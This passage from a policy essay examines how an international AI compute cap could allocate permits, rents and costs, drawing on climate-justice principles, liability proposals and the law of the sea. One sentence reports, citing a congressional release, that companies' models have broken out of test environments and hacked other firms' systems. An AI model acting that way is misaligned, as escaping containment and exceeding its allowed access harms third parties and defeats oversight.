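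This arrangement is a crude way to collect rent, because it takes a share of the whole price. If an hour of compute costs $2 to supply and sells for $3, a quarter of the price is $0.75, which leaves the seller $0.25 of the rent. If the price falls to $2.20, a quarter is $0.55, and the seller loses money on every hour. In an auction, bidders would respond to the lower price by offering less. Because the United States controls the supply, the American Treasury receives the whole charge, even though Chinese customers may bear part of it.

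### Plan A's citizen's dividend

In the Plan A scenario, governments would raise money much as the Sky Trust would. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that they would auction permits for scarce computing and robots and pay out the proceeds. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the cap would keep rising, with economic growth limited to one doubling a year. The permits would stay valuable only if demand grew faster than the cap.

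Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that most of the permit fees would go to American adults, starting at $45,000 each in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035. By comparison, the entire American rent in the worked case would give each adult about $930. In the scenario, the prices of most goods would collapse, so the dividend is pegged to compute and grows as the world produces more. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers the plan's economic projections too optimistic, though not crazy.

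People elsewhere would get much less. Benzinga reports an average of $1,200 a year for about 4 billion adults outside the United States, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The plan excludes China on the assumption that it would have its own AI boom. The American payment would be 38 times the foreign one at the start and 100 times by 2035. With about 270 million American adults, the initial annual payments would total roughly $12 trillion for Americans and $5 trillion for everyone else. If the same people shared that money equally, each would get about $4,000.

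Buteau argues that the dividend keeps voters behind the deal, because those who lost their jobs to AI would not tolerate a treaty that enriched a few firms. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37. That is a good reason to pay Americans, but unemployed people in Kenya would need the money at least as much. The gap between the two payments reflects who would control the chips and whose voters the plan has to win over.

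### Running the chips without keeping the rent

All these schemes leave production with the companies already doing it. If Amazon ran a million H100e in the worked case, it would collect $26.3 billion a year from users and pay $8.8 billion for permits. The remaining $17.5 billion would cover its costs and an ordinary profit. The $8.8 billion could go to Amazon's shareholders, the American Treasury or every person on Earth without changing what Amazon charged. Negotiators could therefore let the current companies run most of the compute, which is efficient, and still divide the permit revenue by population.

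Money would not give other countries control, however. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much say they give people over the machines that produce it. A basic income gives very little. A state investment fund gives more, because it can vote as a shareholder, and individual shareholdings may give more still. Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to fear that the machines' owners will have no reason to keep paying once human labour is worth little. They point out that every developed country supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people.

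Payments between countries are less secure than pensions because the recipients, unlike pensioners, can't vote in the country that pays them. An American president who stopped a dividend to Kenyans would have little to fear from them. Kenya would be in a stronger position if it held permits and leased them to American firms for a year at a time. If the payments stopped, it could refuse to renew the leases, and inspectors would have to switch off the chips that depended on those permits.

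Even that would not protect Kenya from every harmful use of compute. A state with most of the world's running chips could use them to find flaws in other countries' software, design weapons or plan a military campaign, even if it paid all its permit fees. Plan A partly accounts for this by offering other countries datacenters on their own territory and access to the AI systems.

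## Should those who created the risk get less or pay more?

A country with few chips could object that under a treaty it would have to give up building datacenters, and perhaps help pay for inspections, because of a danger that other people created. This objection rests on the contributor-pays principle, known in environmental law as "polluter pays", which holds that whoever causes a problem should pay to deal with it. By this principle, the builders' large holdings of compute are a reason to charge them more rather than give them a larger quota.

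### Cleaning up one's own mess

Shue (1999), in *Global environment and international inequality*, starts from the rule that children should clean up their own mess. Someone who enjoys making a mess and leaves the cleaning to others gains at their expense and without their consent. Shue concludes that the others may demand that this person take on extra burdens in future, at least enough to cancel the unfair advantage. This principle also covers the past, which makes it stronger than the "polluter pays" rule that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974. The OECD rule only required prices to include the cost of pollution from then on.

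Rich countries sometimes reply that poor ones have benefited from industry too, through medicines and technology. Shue answers that poor countries mostly had to pay for these. That answer is weaker for AI, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for free and anyone can download a model like DeepSeek-R1. But a Kenyan student who learns chemistry from a free chatbot never agreed to a risk of catastrophe in return, and her neighbour who has never used a chatbot faces the same risk.

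### Who contributed?

Nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, Caney (2005) therefore distinguishes two versions of the polluter pays principle. One links a single act to a single harm, and the other charges polluters as a group and divides the bill according to how much each emitted. A compute treaty would need the group version, because the treaty responds to what many developers do together.

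However, dividing the bill requires a way to measure how much risk each party created. Climate negotiators can use tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI risk has no equivalent unit. Compute holdings are a rough substitute, and using them would overcharge owners whose chips do harmless work.

The contributors are also varied. Nvidia sold the chips, investors paid for them, customers helped fund the next model with their subscriptions, academics published the methods, and governments encouraged the building. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, deals with part of this problem. It would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers "jointly and severally liable", which means a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Each party's final share would depend on what it contributed to the harm. The bill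 would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers.

Between countries, states would pay for the risk their companies created. In support, *Sharing the Emission Budget* cites a legal argument that if a country's companies emitted so much that dangerous effects were foreseeable, the state probably acted wrongly by encouraging them or failing to limit them.

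Charging the right people is harder for climate change, because many of the emitters are dead. Their descendants might owe something because they benefited, but Caney objects that without industrialisation different people would have met and had different children. People alive today would never have been born, so they cannot be called better off than they would have been. Charging the country, which outlives its citizens, avoids this objection, but it makes people pay for decisions they had no part in and might have opposed.

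Most of these difficulties do not arise for frontier AI because it is so recent. Sam Altman still runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic, the companies they helped found. Caney's second worry applies only if a state pays out of general taxation, because a nurse in Ohio would then be paying for Microsoft's choices. Congress could prevent that by collecting the money from the companies.

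### Did developers know?

Caney thinks it harsh to charge people for harm they could not have foreseen. Shue separates punishment from responsibility. He thinks it would be unfair to make a nineteenth-century factory owner pay double damages for emissions nobody knew were harmful, but fair to make him pay for the damage itself. If the owner did not pay, he would in effect be telling others, "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up", and treating them as servants. Caney replies that having to pay is a burden even when it is not a punishment, and that Shue considers the interests of those harmed but not of those who must pay.

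Leading AI developers can't rely much on Caney's objection. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 98% of the 40 million H100e in the worked case came after that warning.

AI companies kept warning about the technology while they built it. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) notes that Anthropic says the risks are growing, and criticises the company for circulating a draft federal bill much weaker than one already proposed in Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest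 AI bills yet* that in December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

Other companies said less. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of extinction in 2023, and Meta went on to buy very large numbers of chips. Sincere disbelief may clear a company of hypocrisy, but negligence usually depends on what the company should have known. Caney mentions a similar reply about early emitters, that anyone with some reason to suspect harm should have been cautious. By that standard, once hundreds of others had signed the warning, Meta needed better grounds for dismissing it than one scientist's confidence. A treaty that charged only the companies that had voiced concern would also discourage others from voicing it.

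### Would abstaining have helped?

Each developer could argue that if it had stopped, others would have continued, which is a better defence than ignorance. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published by LawAI, a think tank that favours slowing down, accepts that AI progress would not halt even if everyone in Silicon Valley stopped pushing the frontier. Anthropic has gone further and argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier.

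Suppose three factories poison a river, and any two of them would have killed the fish. Each owner can truthfully say that stopping alone would not have saved the fish. If that excused all three, nobody would owe anything for the damage they caused together. It may be a reason to blame each owner less, but it is no reason to make the people downstream pay.

Anthropic's claim is different, because a company that made AI safer on balance would have reduced the risk, but it is also very hard to check. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 about leaving advanced AI to Google, and in 2021 a group worried about safety left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Each new company brought safety research but also added to the competition. A treaty body could credit documented safety work, such as a published method that other developers adopted, without accepting every company's account of what would have happened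 if it had not existed.

The defence that a company could not be cautious while its rivals raced ahead also stops applying when the treaty begins, because all of them are then under the same cap and pay by the same rule.

### What training leaves behind

Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, but a chip that ran in 2024 uses up no safe capacity once its owner switches it off. The trained model and the knowledge of how to build it remain. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and better algorithms may force the parties to lower the cap. Chip holdings are a poor measure of this lasting contribution to the risk, because a university group with 100 chips that publishes a much better training method may add more to it than a cloud company with 100,000. An accurate charge would therefore have to cover publishing, which would discourage the openness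 that also spreads safety methods and lets outsiders check the companies' claims.

Shue's principle deals with costs already imposed, and most of the harm from frontier AI has not happened. Some harm has occurred. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies' models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. But the main danger is a catastrophe that might leave nobody to pay compensation or receive it.

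A charge for the risk, set in advance, could far exceed what companies earn from the chips. Suppose frontier AI on the scale of the worked case had a one in a thousand chance each year of killing everyone, or 8.2 million expected deaths a year. Even at $1 million a life, less than a tenth of what American regulators typically use, the charge would be $205,000 a year per H100e, about eight times the chip's revenue at $3 an hour. A risk that large is a reason to forbid the activity. If a cap and good inspection cut the chance to one in a million, the charge would fall to $205, which a company could easily pay. No one can estimate these probabilities precisely, so it is more practical to bill companies for the cost of keeping the risk down. American nuclear plants, for example, pay fees that cover most of their regulator's budget even in years when nothing goes wrong.

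### Charging beneficiaries, or those who can afford it

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gain from harm that others caused owe something for it. Caney points out that this abandons contributor-pays, because a beneficiary may have done nothing to cause the harm. Norway has no frontier developer, but its wealth fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia, so Norway would owe a good deal for the profits on those shares. The puzzle about who would have been born hardly arises, since most of the gains came within the last few years to people who were already alive. The gains would be hard to measure, however, especially for people who used AI for free.

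The ability-to-pay principle assigns costs by wealth, regardless of who caused a problem or benefited from it. Shue's version is that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common project. He imagines three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, the third of whom needs $750 to survive. If everyone gives a third, the first two still live comfortably, but the third is left with $600, too little to survive. Shue adds that it is unfair to ask people who lack necessities for any sacrifice unless someone guarantees them a minimum. He compares this to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend another person's roof. An AI catastrophe would reach Malawi too, so Malawi has more at stake in an AI treaty than that man has in the roof, but it still has more urgent uses for its money than inspecting datacenters in Virginia.

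Shue argued that his principles all assign the initial costs of protecting the global environment to rich industrial countries. When the principles are applied to compute, their results differ much more. The table divides an illustrative verification cost of $10 billion a year, using the United Nations' scale of budget contributions for 2025–2027 to measure ability to pay.

| Basis of the charge | United States | China | Everyone else |
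|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, measured by holdings | $7.2 billion (72%) | $1.0 billion (10%) | $1.8 billion (18%) |
| Ability to pay, on the UN scale | $2.2 billion (22%) | $2.0 billion (20%) | $5.8 billion (58%) |
| The same amount for every person | $0.4 billion (4%) | $1.7 billion (17%) | $7.9 billion (79%) |

If countries paid in proportion to the chips they own, the United States would pay 72% of the treaty's costs, more than three times its share on the UN scale, which caps any country at 22%. China would pay half as much as on the UN scale. Germany and Japan, which are rich but own few chips, would also prefer this contributor-pays rule.

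The principles of contribution and ability to pay can work together. Caney considers a poor country that pollutes heavily and later becomes rich for unrelated reasons. It would be wrong to charge the country while it was poor, but it should pay once it can. Contribution would then determine who owes, and ability to pay would determine when and how much others can demand.

### The same chips as credit and as debt

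American owners could thus cite their 28.8 million H100e to justify a large quota, while other countries could use the same figure to argue that those owners should pay more. An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) accuses states that deny historical responsibility of trying to keep all the benefits of their economic processes while evading the costs of pollution. A builder who claimed credit for frontier AI but denied responsibility for the risk could face the same accusation.

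To be consistent, AI builders and their critics must each judge credit and blame by the same standard. If OpenAI argues that someone else would have built frontier AI anyway, that reduces both its blame for the risk and its credit for the benefits, since someone else would have produced those too. Similarly, critics who hold that public money and inherited knowledge produced most of the compute can't also hold the builders solely responsible for the danger.

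AI builders can deserve a return for the good they did and still owe something for the risk they created. A surgeon who saves a patient's life but carelessly damages a nerve has earned the fee and also owes damages. Customers have already paid the builders for much of the good they did, but nobody has charged the builders for the risk. In an earlier debate over a Californian bill, LawAI similarly argued that strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

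The builders' best answer is that prices did not capture all the benefits. If a free model helps a million students, its developer earns nothing from them but would pay in full for any damage. That is a good argument for subsidising free access or giving the developer a credit against its bill. It does not justify a larger share of permits, because the students gained from the service, not from the developer's right to run 72% of the world's compute.

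### A smaller quota, a charge, liability or insurance

*Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* contrasts scholars who treat climate policy as the fair division of atmospheric space with others who treat it as correcting past wrongs. A smaller quota combines the two approaches, because it changes the division to correct a past wrong. If permits were tradable, the smaller quota would work much like a fine. At $1 per H100e-hour, permits for about 820,000 H100e would cover the American bill of $7.2 billion a year. Losing those permits would barely reduce a quota of 28.8 million, but it would take nearly half of the 1.7 million the United States would have under equal division. If the treaty prohibited trade, the cut would idle working chips, and some of the burden would fall on customers who had nothing to do with the risk.

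A charge for verification and safety research would be simpler, but its design determines who pays. Suppose the treaty collected $10 billion through a fee of $250 a year on each H100e in use, or about 3 cents an hour. With supply fixed, users would still pay $3 an hour, so operators would bid 3 cents less for permits. If states held the permits in proportion to population, countries other than the United States would bear about 96% of the cost. If the charge were instead based on what each company owned before the treaty, the companies that contributed to the risk would bear it, because they couldn't recover it by bidding less.

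Liability has the advantage of making companies pay for the harm they cause instead of the chips they hold, so a careless company with few chips could owe more than a careful one with many. In the United States, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in late 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This fits Shue's view of responsibility closely, since it protects people who never agreed to the risk and does not require the developer to have meant harm. The bill would also impose civil penalties, but these punish violations of its rules and need not go to anyone who was hurt. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican.

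Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let victims of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model recover damages without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control.

Liability depends on a functioning court and a company that can still pay. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more from a disaster that costs $5 trillion than from one that costs $500 billion, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, warns that the prospect of lawsuits may also lead developers to avoid investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Under a cap, the parties would need that information to decide how much compute is safe.

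Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that money is available for moderate disasters. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and promise to contribute if any plant in the country has a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, with premiums that rose with the scale of their training and fell with better security. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, cautions that a duty to insure can't replace liability. If companies don't expect courts to hold them liable, premiums no longer reflect the risk. Insurers would also have no past catastrophes on which to base prices, and no policy could pay out after the worst catastrophe.

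## Is there a reason to reward investment when the aim is to limit capacity?

Charging developers for risk and dividing permits by population would both lower the return on frontier AI. Builders could object that people invest only when they expect a return, so a treaty that did either would leave everyone with less. This argument depends on whether paying builders gets useful things built, not on whether they deserve anything.

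For most goods, it makes sense to reward investment because the reward encourages more of it. A patent makes a new drug expensive for some years, and societies accept this because the profits help pay for the next drug. Returns matter for compute too. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. They would hardly have planned to spend this much without hope of profit.

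Under a binding cap, however, the parties have agreed not to increase total compute. In the worked case, the world would have 40 million H100e whether American owners kept all of their $252 billion a year in scarcity rent or none of it.

### What a treaty would still need people to do

Chips would still wear out and need replacing. The $2 an hour left after buying a permit would pay for that, so owners wouldn't need free permits. But they would need to know they could get permits for as long as a chip lasts. Five-year permits would give them that assurance, regardless of who owned chips in 2026, but the one-year leases that would give Kenya the most bargaining power would not.

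Other useful work would also need funding, and a quota based on holdings would be a poor way to provide it.

| Work the treaty needs | A suitable reward | Effect of a quota based on holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out chips | The rental price, with permits that last as long as a chip | Favours past buyers over whoever buys the next chip |
| Saving electricity | Lower power bills, plus a tax on emissions | Adds nothing |
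| Securing datacenters | Permits only for owners who meet a security standard | Pays careless owners as much as careful ones |
| Building verification hardware | Public contracts to buy it | Misses designers who own few chips |
| Safety research | Grants, computing time, and prizes for methods that others adopt | Favours large owners over small groups with good ideas |
| Keeping factories ready to expand | A yearly fee for standby capacity | Pays chip buyers instead of chipmakers |

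Security and verification need public support because the benefits go mostly to people who don't own the datacenter. If thieves copy a dangerous model, its developer loses some business, but everyone else faces the danger. IFP recommends writing guidelines for protecting trained models from theft and testing them in a government facility. The technology for monitoring datacenters also needs work, which Astral Codex Ten expects to take one to two years. A government could order the equipment in advance from whichever company designed it best.

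Paying for the ability to expand later is harder to do safely. Plan A is meant to be temporary. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, it would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* warns against going too slowly as well as too fast, because the agreement could eventually collapse, as arms control treaties have, or a hidden project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed could catch up after a decade or more. If the cap is going to rise, someone has to keep chip factories and engineers available. Otherwise chipmakers would close production lines, since replacing worn-out chips would use little more than a quarter of 2026 production.

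Governments already pay some power stations to stand ready for cold evenings, and a treaty could likewise pay chipmakers to keep factories on standby. A yearly fee would suit chipmakers better than a promise of future permits because, as Finke points out, it remains unclear which conditions should relax the limits. But standby factories would also help a country that wanted to break the treaty. At the 2026 rate of production, they could add compute equal to three-quarters of the capped stock in a year, so the fee should go only to factories under joint inspection.

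Targeted payments can also backfire. Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* describes a United Nations programme that gave chemical companies carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were so valuable that companies, most of them in China, made extra refrigerant as wastefully as possible to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped paying for the credits in 2013. A treaty that paid owners for every chip they scrapped would likewise encourage them to acquire extra chips just to scrap them.

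### The trouble with rewarding efficiency

If a cap counts operations, developers can use less electricity per operation without undermining it, but getting more capability from each operation lets them do things under the cap that used to require exceeding it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown say that as training costs fall, more developers can afford to train a model of a given quality, and each developer can train a better model than before.

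Suppose better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given result every year. After three years, 40 million H100e could do as much as 320 million can today. The limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for a single training run would also become less restrictive. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much, so after two years a developer could legally train an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better development methods could make their agreement less effective, and they would ban research that advances toward superintelligence.

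A cap raises the price of compute, which strengthens the incentive to use less of it even if the treaty offers no reward. If compute costs $3 an hour instead of $2, each hour saved is worth 50% more. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls had this effect in China, where DeepSeek matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Giving developers extra permits for efficient algorithms would reward them a second time for making the cap less effective.

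Efficient algorithms have benefits, such as cheaper services for hospitals. The parties could allow these algorithms and lower the cap as they improved. But then a company that published a better method would shrink everyone's quota, including its own, so it might prefer to keep the method secret. Paying companies cash to disclose such methods to inspectors would work better than giving them more permits.

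Bornstein and Bedi's own proposal, from January 2026, would reward efficiency with tradable allowances of electrical power. Each company would receive:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power that regulators allow for each operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but regulators could raise it for clean energy or lower it for violations and monopolistic behaviour. What the company may then do depends on its own efficiency:

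permitted operations = allowance ÷ the company's power use per operation

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computing. Each receives an allowance of 100 units of power. A company that needs 0.8 units of power per unit of computing may perform 125 units of computing, while one that needs 1.25 may perform only 80. The efficient company could instead stay at 100 and sell its 20 spare allowances to the other.

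The scheme aims to cut emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete, not to limit what AI can do. It covers only the running of finished models, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on development would be harsh and damage leading research. Their formula also lets allowances grow. If regulators treated the efficient company's 125 units as its new output and kept the benchmark the same, its next allowance would permit 156 units. Because output reflects a company's current size, the largest companies would still receive the most.

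Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under their scheme than without it. In their model, each company's use is:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

Adding a permit price lowers the amount of compute companies use, but only if the cost of computing stays the same. If computing costs $2 per unit and a permit costs $1, companies pay $3. If better chips then cut the cost of computing to $1, companies pay $2 again and use as much compute as they did before the scheme. A fixed total of permits would prevent this, since the permit price would rise to $2.

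### Keeping faith with investors without starting a rush

Investors in other industries would notice how a treaty treated chip owners. A company planning a vaccine factory might hesitate if it thought governments would later make the factory worthless. Governments could reassure such investors by tying the cap to a specific danger and repaying part of what chip owners had spent.

Expected regulation can also improve investment. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) finds evidence that after the first Clean Air Act in 1963, American electric utilities invested in anticipation of stricter rules. Plants that opened after that year coped better when enforcement tightened under the 1970 act. A company that expected a compute cap could similarly design its datacenters for inspection from the start.

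Promising to honour all past investment would create a different problem. Costello and Grainger model companies that are free to pollute now but expect a permit market later. If free permits will depend on past use, a company expands until:

profit on the last unit = −(discount factor × probability of a market × value of the permits that unit earns)

The minus sign means the company keeps expanding even when extra units lose money, because those units earn it permits. Pollution therefore ends up higher than if nobody had expected regulation.

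For compute, the incentive could be large. Suppose a company expects to receive a free five-year permit for every H100e it owns. At $1 an hour, each permit is worth $43,800. If the company sees a 10% chance of a cap, the prospect of a permit is worth $4,380 before discounting, or about 14% of the $31,000 price of an H100. At a 50% chance it is worth $21,900, so the rush to buy chips would intensify as negotiators approached agreement. If every company doubled its purchases, none would gain a larger share of a fixed total, but the world would have twice as many new chips to bring under control.

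Costello and Grainger also simulated a permit market for 4,898 fishing companies on the high seas, using satellite data on their boats. When the companies expected grandfathering, fish stocks and overall welfare were lower than with no regulation. No such market exists, but people do act ahead of new rules. Costello and Grainger cite a study which found that fishing in an area more than doubled after it was announced as a future marine reserve. Those crews were trying to fish before a ban took effect, though, and were not competing for permits.

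In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Benefits of Flipping Environmental Market Rules* (2023), Grainger explains that regulators could surprise companies when such markets were new, but can't any more. Costello and Grainger doubt that regulators can still find a past period when nobody expected a market. A past baseline still gives companies less to gain by rushing to buy chips, because chips bought after the baseline period wouldn't increase their allowances. The EPA, for example, based American allowances for HFCs on each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, though the law creating the system dates from 2020.

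Costello and Grainger prefer "reverse-grandfathering", under which companies that used more before the market opened get fewer free permits. With the right formula, companies would hold back as much as if regulation had already begun. But companies that think a cap is unlikely would respond only to a very steep penalty, and the largest users might give up their free permits and buy what they need. Suppose every company started with a million free permits and lost one for every ten chips it owned. A company with 10 million chips would get none, so the formula would give it no reason to stop buying chips.

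Governments could avoid both problems by announcing now that chips bought after a stated date will earn no free permits and no compensation. They could still repay some of what owners spent before then. Later buyers would have fair warning, and a vaccine company would have little reason to expect similar treatment.

### When an incentive is a bargaining demand

Some of these payments would go to companies that could do the work without them. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, examined a similar case, Britain's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut said that talented people would work harder and the poor would benefit. Cohen accepted this for the sake of argument, but pointed out that talented people would be choosing to work less at the higher rate.

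Cohen compared high earners' argument to a kidnapper's. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that this child will come home only if the parents pay, so the parents should pay. A friend could offer the same argument as sound advice, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify himself, because he is the reason the child is missing. Cohen did not think high earners were as bad as kidnappers, but he thought they too have to justify the choice their argument depends on.

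A cloud company might tell Kenya that securing the company's datacenters would make the world safer, but that it will secure them only if it gets a large quota. Kenya could ask why an ordinary profit isn't enough. If the company says it would leave the business without the large quota, it may be bluffing, since it would still earn a normal return by staying.

Cohen partly accepted some of his critics' replies. He allowed extra pay for unusually burdensome work, as compensation for the burden. By the same reasoning, a treaty should cover the real cost of security. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggested some people may be unable to perform at their best without a reward, and Cohen admitted he hadn't disproved this. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't may go bankrupt, but a standard that binds them all removes that difficulty. Scheffler also defends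 a right to give one's own interests some extra weight. Cohen agreed, but thought a modest right of this kind could not justify extremes of wealth and poverty.

Cohen also conceded that his objection doesn't apply if talented people claim to deserve their pay or to be entitled to it. Builders can make such claims, but then they are no longer arguing from incentives, and they have a much weaker claim to permits than to chips. Cohen's lectures don't cover returns on invested capital. A pension fund that buys shares in a datacenter has members to support and could invest their money elsewhere, so it has a good case for an ordinary return, but not for the scarcity rent.

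A later reply, *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017), distinguishes incentives that people demand from incentives that others offer them. If Kenya and its partners invite bids for better verification hardware, the winning company hasn't extorted anyone. Public contracts are closer to an offered incentive than is a quota that current holders of compute demand before they will join the cap.

Cohen's criticism also applies only among people who owe one another a justification. He recalled that British governments in the 1960s planned around Swiss bankers' reactions without asking the bankers to justify them. Negotiators might treat American chip owners the same way. But Cohen noted that anyone who thinks all people should form one community would expect rich countries to justify their demands to poor ones.

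*Justice for We But Not for Me* (2009), a commentary on Cohen, observes that giving in to an unjust demand may still be prudent. If the United States would join only in return for a larger quota, other countries might reasonably agree. They could also set an end date for the extra quota and record it as a concession, so that American owners could not later cite it as proof of a right.

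## Which legal model fits: common heritage or permanent sovereignty?

A compute treaty that gave American owners a larger quota could present it either as a concession or as recognition of something that was already theirs. International law has a principle to support each view. Under the common heritage of mankind, no state may own a resource and everyone shares its benefits. Under permanent sovereignty, each state controls the natural resources in its own territory. Diplomats developed both principles largly with minerals in mind, and neither fits a datacenter well.

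### From Pardo's speech to a seabed authority

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, described potato-shaped lumps of ore, called nodules, that cover parts of the Pacific floor. He cited estimates that they held enough copper for 6,000 years. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) records his warning that existing law encouraged whoever had the technology to take the seabed. He predicted a scramble bigger than the colonial one in Africa and Asia, in which "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer".

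The idea was older than the speech. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) traces it to the nineteenth-century jurist Andrés Bello and quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1966 that the deep seas should remain "the legacy of all human beings". Pardo added a proposal for an agency that would control the seabed "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries". He did not want the United Nations to run it, because states that could mine the seabed were unlikely to accept a body in which small countries had equal votes.

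Pardo chose the term "common heritage" over "common property" because ownership has traditionally included a right to misuse what one owns. Elisabeth Mann Borgese's introduction to his *The Common Heritage* (1975) explains that nobody owns the heritage, the international community manages every use of it, and everyone shares the benefits.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies the common heritage principle to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls "the Area". Its *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* bars states and companies from claiming any part of the Area. All rights in its resources belong to "mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the International Seabed Authority acts. The Authority must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries, and states may use the Area only for peaceful purposes.

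The convention also requires a company that wants a mining site to propose an area large enough for two mines. The Authority reserves half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company, and the applicant may mine the other half. Since the Authority chooses which half to reserve, the applicant has a reason to make the halves equally valuable. In the original version, the company also had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy it on the open market. Developing countries mining a reserved site could demand the same.

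### What it cost to bring rich countries in

The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom rejected the convention in 1982, mainly because of the mining rules. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) removed most of what they disliked.

| | 1982 convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mining companies must sell it to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or form joint ventures |
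| The Enterprise | Member states fund its first mine | It starts with joint ventures, and states owe it no funding |
| Production | A ceiling protects countries that mine the same metals on land | No ceiling, but some financial help for those countries |
| Decisions | Poorer countries have more influence | Each main interest group on the Authority's council can block decisions |

*Section 5. Transfer of Technology*, ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's copy of that part of the agreement, still lets the Authority ask companies and their governments to cooperate if the market fails to supply the technology. This is much weaker than requiring a sale. Nandan and colleagues consider the changes an improvement because the changes gave investors stable rules and opened the seabed to every qualified company.

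The agreement kept the ban on ownership, the Authority and the reserved sites. It even promised a council seat to whichever country had the world's largest economy when the convention took effect. Germany and the United Kingdom then joined. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. Developing countries had made large concessions mostly to attract the United States, and it still hasn't joined. Negotiators of a compute cap could avoid this by granting any extra American quota only once the United States ratifies the treaty.

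Common heritage has done worse in space. The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. The agreement had only 17 parties after Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Its rule for sharing benefits gives special consideration to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. So common heritage doesn't have to mean equal shares, and a compute cap based on it could also recognize chip owners' investment.

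### When a capable state acts alone

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) has 172 parties. In April 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining under an American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then announced that it would seek American permission through a subsidiary. Two of the firm's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, according to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

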